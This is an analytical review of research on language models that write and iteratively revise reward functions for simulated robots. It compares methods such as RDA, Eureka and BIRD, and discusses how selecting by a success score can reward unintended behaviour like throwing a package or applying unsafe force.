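Lee and colleagues designed RDA to give the search more information than a success rate. A vision-language model first splits the user's instruction into subtasks, usually five to ten, and writes several candidate rewards. Each is a weighted sum with terms for the subtasks. The search then runs for five rounds:

1. A program trains a policy on each candidate and records three attempts.
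2. For each attempt, the model reads 20 video frames along with the values of the reward's components. It scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains each score.
3. The program averages the scores and picks the candidate with the highest average.
4. The model summarises that candidate's recurring failures. It can reword one subtask if the wording contributed to a failure, and it then writes revised rewards.

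In one printed example, a humanoid robot has to push a package to a target. The model split the instruction into seven subtasks. The third was to place both hands on the rear of the package, but the trained robot leaned on it with its torso instead. The model scored this subtask 0.5, reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands, and changed the reward to match. The new code multiplies the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. Like the product R′ in the phone-call example, this product is zero unless both conditions hold, so the robot gets no reward for moving the package forward with its torso alone.

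The selection rule averages the subtask scores, so every subtask has the same weight. In the printed example, the seven scores add up to 4.5, for an average of 0.64, and perfect hand contact would raise the average to only 0.71. If the model had split the instruction into two subtasks about hands and five about everything else, hand contact would have counted twice as much. The user therefore sets the weights without knowing it, because they depend on how the model splits the instruction.

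### Pushing the package or throwing it

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 16 simulated tasks, using GPT-5, the same instructions and the same compute budget for both. Twelve are short ManiSkill tasks for a robot arm, such as plugging in a charger. The other four, from HumanoidBench, are longer and involve the whole body. The researchers measured success with each benchmark's own yes-or-no test, and alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate how well videos of the policy matched the instruction.

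| Tasks and measure | Hand-written reward | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, alignment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ManiSkill, success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HumanoidBench, alignment | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| HumanoidBench, success | 0.08 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.42 |

RDA and Eureka did about equally well on the short tasks, except for the charger task, which only RDA solved. There are few ways to put a peg in a hole, so a policy that succeeds has usually followed the instruction. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies succeeded slightly more often than RDA's but followed the instructions much less closely.

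In the package task, both systems received the instruction to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the target. Eureka's policy threw the package instead. The success test checks only whether the package is within 10 centimetres of the target, so an accurate throw counts as much as a careful push. The instruction could influence the code that GPT-5 wrote for Eureka, but not the choice between candidates.

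RDA's policy on this task reached full success early in the search, when its alignment was only 0.30. Stopping there would have kept a policy that had the robot lean on the package. Over the later rounds, alignment rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

Model judges both select the rewards and rate the results, and the scale of the ratings is uncertain. Lee and colleagues say they divide ratings of 1 to 5 by 5, so the lowest possible score is 0.2, but they report 0.08 for the hand-written reward on the package task. But a throw is easy to recognise on video, so the main finding on this task doesn't depend on small differences between ratings.

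### Which part of RDA made the difference

Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time and tested each version on the charger and package tasks. These are the averages over both tasks:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Starts training from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses recorded attempts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also uses subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

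Starting from an earlier policy made little difference, so this advantage is less likely to explain RDA's lead. Analyzing recorded attempts accounted for most of the improvement. Subtasks mainly helped the robot insert the charger.

Lee and colleagues attribute the large improvement to visual feedback, but besides the video, the model also reads the value of each reward component at each recorded moment when it writes its diagnosis. In the printed example for the charger task, the robot holds the charger in front of the socket and never pushes it in. According to the diagnosis, the position component levels off at about 0.72, so the robot has little incentive to move the last centimetre. A model could have inferred much of this from the numbers alone. Testing a version with the same logs but no images would show how much the video adds.

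The number of candidates per round also had a large effect on success. With one candidate, full RDA had a success rate of 0.20 despite its detailed feedback, well below Eureka's 0.50 with its normal number of candidates. RDA's success rate rose to 0.51 with two candidates and 1.00 with eight.

### Six methods with the same budget

Studies that introduce a new method usually compare it with one or two older ones, on tasks and settings that the researchers chose. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tries to compare methods under the same conditions. Its BIRD framework describes 14 published methods as settings of a single program, so two methods that share a step run the same code for it. The researchers compared six of them on 21 tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all but one method used 40 policies per search.

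Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RF-Agent* that Eureka discards too much by keeping only the best reward function, and that evolutionary searches such as REvolve also make poor use of past results. Their method keeps every reward function in a tree, where each branch records a series of revisions. To choose which one to revise next, a program adds up three quantities: how well that reward and its descendants have scored, a bonus if the search has rarely visited it, and the language model's estimate of its potential. The last two shrink over time, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on what has worked. The language model then revises the chosen reward's structure or weights, borrows components from high-scoring rewards, reasons over the branch's history, or tries something deliberately different. Another of the six methods, R*, swaps components between rewards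 without using the language model and adjusts the rewards' numerical values to fit automated comparisons of behaviour.

REvolve performed best on three of the four benchmarks and came behind RDA on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. Gao and colleagues' tree search had no clear advantage here, although they report that it outperformed earlier methods on 17 tasks. The shared budget may have hurt the tree search, since BIRD ran it for five rounds instead of 11.

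REvolve's result in BIRD supports its search method but not its use of human preferences, because BIRD replaced REvolve's human evaluators with the automatic scores that Eureka uses. BIRD also reduced REvolve's sub-populations from 13 to three so that none would be nearly empty. It found no clear benefit from adding two sub-populations to other methods, so the source of REvolve's lead remains uncertain.

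### Four helpful choices out of thirty

To find out which parts matter, the researchers switched on 30 design choices one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever a choice applied. They used nine tasks with five searches for each combination. Only four choices clearly improved the benchmark score:

- **Keeping the policy from its best moment.** A policy can get worse late in training. This choice evaluates the saved version that earned the most under the candidate's own reward, instead of the final version. It needs no outside measure of success.
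- **Summarising the feedback.** The language model reads a short account of the results in place of the full output.
- **Ranking by task success.** The search compares candidates by whether their policies complete the task.
- **Remembering four turns.** The prompt includes the last four turns of the conversation about earlier attempts.

Two of these choices change how the search evaluates candidates, and the other two change the language model's input. None of them adds an elaborate search procedure. The 26 choices without a clear benefit include several from earlier methods, such as splitting the task into subtasks, reporting each reward component separately and keeping a population of 16 survivors. They also include some of the researchers' own ideas, such as using a vision-language model to judge repeatedly.

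A finding of "no clear benefit" does not rule out a benefit. On three of the nine tasks, existing methods already scored close to the maximum, which left little room for any choice to help. The four successes are uncertain too. With 30 comparisons and 95% confidence intervals, chance alone would make one or two intervals exclude zero, and about half of those would look like improvements. Most of the four successes are therefore likely to be real, but it is not certain that all of them are.

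Some of the benefit of ranking by task success is also expected, because the same success signal determines the benchmark score on Meta-World. The benefit shows that selecting by a measure improves results on that measure, which is useful if the measure captures what the user wants.

### What later rounds add

Extra rounds also brought diminishing returns in the comparison, probably because most rewards are weighted sums. Once the first round has supplied sensible components, the language model mainly changes their coefficients. For example, a revision might raise the coefficient for reaching a button from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing what the reward measures.

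The researchers looked for further evidence with EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions. The distance is 0 when both lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On Meta-World, the first-round rewards of Eureka, RDA and CARD were only about 0.2 from the benchmark's hand-written reward, which the language model had not seen. Over five rounds the average distance rose slightly, by at most 0.06. Distance had almost no correlation with the benchmark score, so the later rounds improved policies without moving towards the hand-written reward. This doesn't directly confirm that the changes were small, because a reward can change a lot and stay equally far from the hand-written one.

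In another experiment, researchers ran Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks and varied how they divided a fixed number of candidates among rounds, from one per round to all in a single round. With 16 candidates, the division made no difference on seven tasks, but on the three harder ones, a single round without feedback did worst. With 80 candidates, a single round did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight, even on the hardest tasks.

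Feedback and a larger pool of candidate rewards can therefore partly replace each other. If a language model writes 80 rewards and an accurate score identifies the best, the search may work without giving the model feedback. Feedback is more useful when only 16 training runs are possible. This fits the restless-bandit results, where better scores seemed to explain much of the advantage of external selection.

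### Prompt content or feedback?

Feedback prompts often contain both results and general advice, and either could lead to an improvement. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the two on small grid-world puzzles. In DoorKey, the program has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor adds a search along a corridor.

The method has Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, write a reward, then briefly trains a policy on it and applies fixed rules to detect problems. If the policy earns a high reward but rarely succeeds, the next prompt includes a warning that the policy may be collecting bonuses without solving the puzzle. If the reward and the success rate are both very low, the warning is that the bonuses may be too weak. Haiku can revise the reward up to three times before full training.

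These are the success rates when the researchers removed parts of the feedback:

| What Haiku received | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One query, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision with success and reward figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Figures and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Figures, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The figures alone did little. The fixed list, which is the same for every reward function, recovered much of the gap, especially on KeyCorridor. The specific warnings raised both averages further, but with ten searches per version, these gains could easily be due to chance. So part of the apparent benefit of diagnosis came from advice that the researchers could have put in the first prompt.

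The researchers then tested that directly by giving both versions a full description of the puzzle and the list of mistakes from the start. Each pair began with the same reward function. Across Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two puzzles, the effect of revision ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. DeepSeek's first attempts already solved DoorKey 99.5% of the time, which left almost no room to improve.

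Another control, with the same four queries and amount of training, generated two candidates, kept the better one and revised it twice without the warnings. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnostic method, but these differences are also within the margin of error. Simple selection therefore did at least as well as targeted diagnosis in this test, and a better prompt reduced the need for both. This gives some support to prompting, although each puzzle has a single goal and so involves no trade-offs between objectives.

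### Two recipes built from simple choices

The BIRD researchers also combined helpful choices into a new method. They started from RDA, tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one clearly beat it. The result, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA:

1. The language model explains its design before writing the code, an idea from RF-Agent.
2. The search evaluates each policy at its best moment under its own reward.
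3. The judge scores behaviour on a continuous scale, in place of RDA's three steps.
4. The judge reads measurements of the robot's state as well as video frames.
5. A new candidate replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

ERA-S differs from ERA-U in one setting. It ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal instead of the vision-language model's rating.

ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and the order stayed the same when the researchers left out the tasks they had used during development. The ranking is based on how often one method's search beats another's on the same task, not by how much. ERA-S had the highest average on nine of the 20 tasks that could distinguish the methods, and older methods had the highest on seven.

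It is harder to tell which of the five additions matter. The configuration two steps before the final one led RDA by only 0.01 on the development tasks, while the final one led by 0.21. The final version evaluated policies at their best moment, but it also restored the full 40 training runs and no longer ended training early. The earlier configuration had used about a third as much training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

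The comparison between ERA-S and ERA-U is cleaner because only the selection score changes. A direct measure of the task worked better than a model's judgement of video, much as Verma and colleagues' simulator scorer beat their language-model scorer. But ERA-S selects by a signal close or identical to the one used to grade it, so its advantage could shrink or disappear if a user's real goal differs from the benchmark's.

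### High scores for strange behaviour

In the human study from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' judgements of completion correlated fairly well with benchmark scores on Meta-World (0.78), but poorly on Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26). The last two figures are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 0.00 to 0.76 and 0.04 to 0.47.

Nine of 67 HumanoidBench clips earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs while moving forward, and the benchmark rewards this as walking or crawling.

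To test whether reinforcement learning, which often finds odd solutions, was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The benchmark's reward therefore fails to distinguish walking from these movements, and a better search would not fix that.

A more serious example comes from Assistax, where a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's arm scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. The search did not use Assistax's reward based on human preferences, which could have revealed the problem because the policy did badly on it.

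For contact force, the highest value matters more than the average, because averaging can hide a single moment of dangerous force. BIRD's own score for Assistax depends partly on contact force, but it is a share of 1,000 time steps, so one step with dangerous force would lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

External selection favors the objectives that someone has scored, as these cases and the thrown package show. A stronger search can make results worse on the objectives left out. Suppose the scored and unscored qualities of candidates are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5. The best of eight candidates on the scored quality will be about 1.4 standard deviations above average on it and about 0.7 below average on the other. The best of 40 will be about 2.2 above and 1.1 below. If the correlation is positive, selection improves both qualities, which may be why Eureka's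 success-based search followed instructions well on the short ManiSkill tasks.

### Adding the missing objective

A defender of external selection can reply that the user should score whatever is missing, and there is good evidence for this. RDA scored how the humanoid moved the package, and its alignment improved with little loss in success rate. Verma and colleagues' program cut unintended shifts by more than two-thirds once it scored them, whereas an instruction in the prompt had little effect. For the scratching robot, the user could reject any candidate whose force ever exceeds a safe limit.

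Someone has to think of an objective before the score can cover it. Few people who ask for a walking robot would think to rule out hopping backwards, and the task description usually leaves such expectations unstated. Prompting has some advantage because a language model may add a term for smooth or upright movement without being asked. That term can shape the candidates, but it won't affect which one is selected unless the score also covers that quality.

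Some qualities are also hard to score. The two raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion. They were confident in all their naturalness ratings for the humanoids, but in only 47% of those for Assistax. A vision-language model used as a judge also has difficulty scoring anything the camera doesn't show. Giving it measurements, as ERA-U does, helps it score speed or force if the user knows which measurements matter.

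A proxy that doesn't fit the task can do harm. Wang and colleagues applied their warning rules to two simulated running tasks that have no yes-or-no measure of success. Their program recorded the success rate as zero, so it warned in every round that the policy was exploiting its reward. In response, Haiku removed useful parts of the reward function. The researchers then replaced the rule with one that tracks whether returns are falling, which ended the false warnings but produced no clear gain in performance.

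Each new objective also makes it necessary to decide again how to combine scores. If scores are averaged over subtasks, a lot of progress can make up for a little dangerous force, which a hard limit would prevent. Objectives can also conflict during training, before any policy is selected. Lee and colleagues found that when a humanoid had to catch a basketball and throw it into a hoop, the reward for catching discouraged the robot from trying to throw. If every candidate has this fault, no selection rule can produce a policy that does both.

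Watching the chosen policy can catch problems that nobody thought to score. The BIRD researchers noticed by watching that some camera angles hid the result from the vision-language model, and they re-recorded those clips. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. But a person watching the scratching robot might see only an arm resting on a patient, so a sensor would still have to measure the force.
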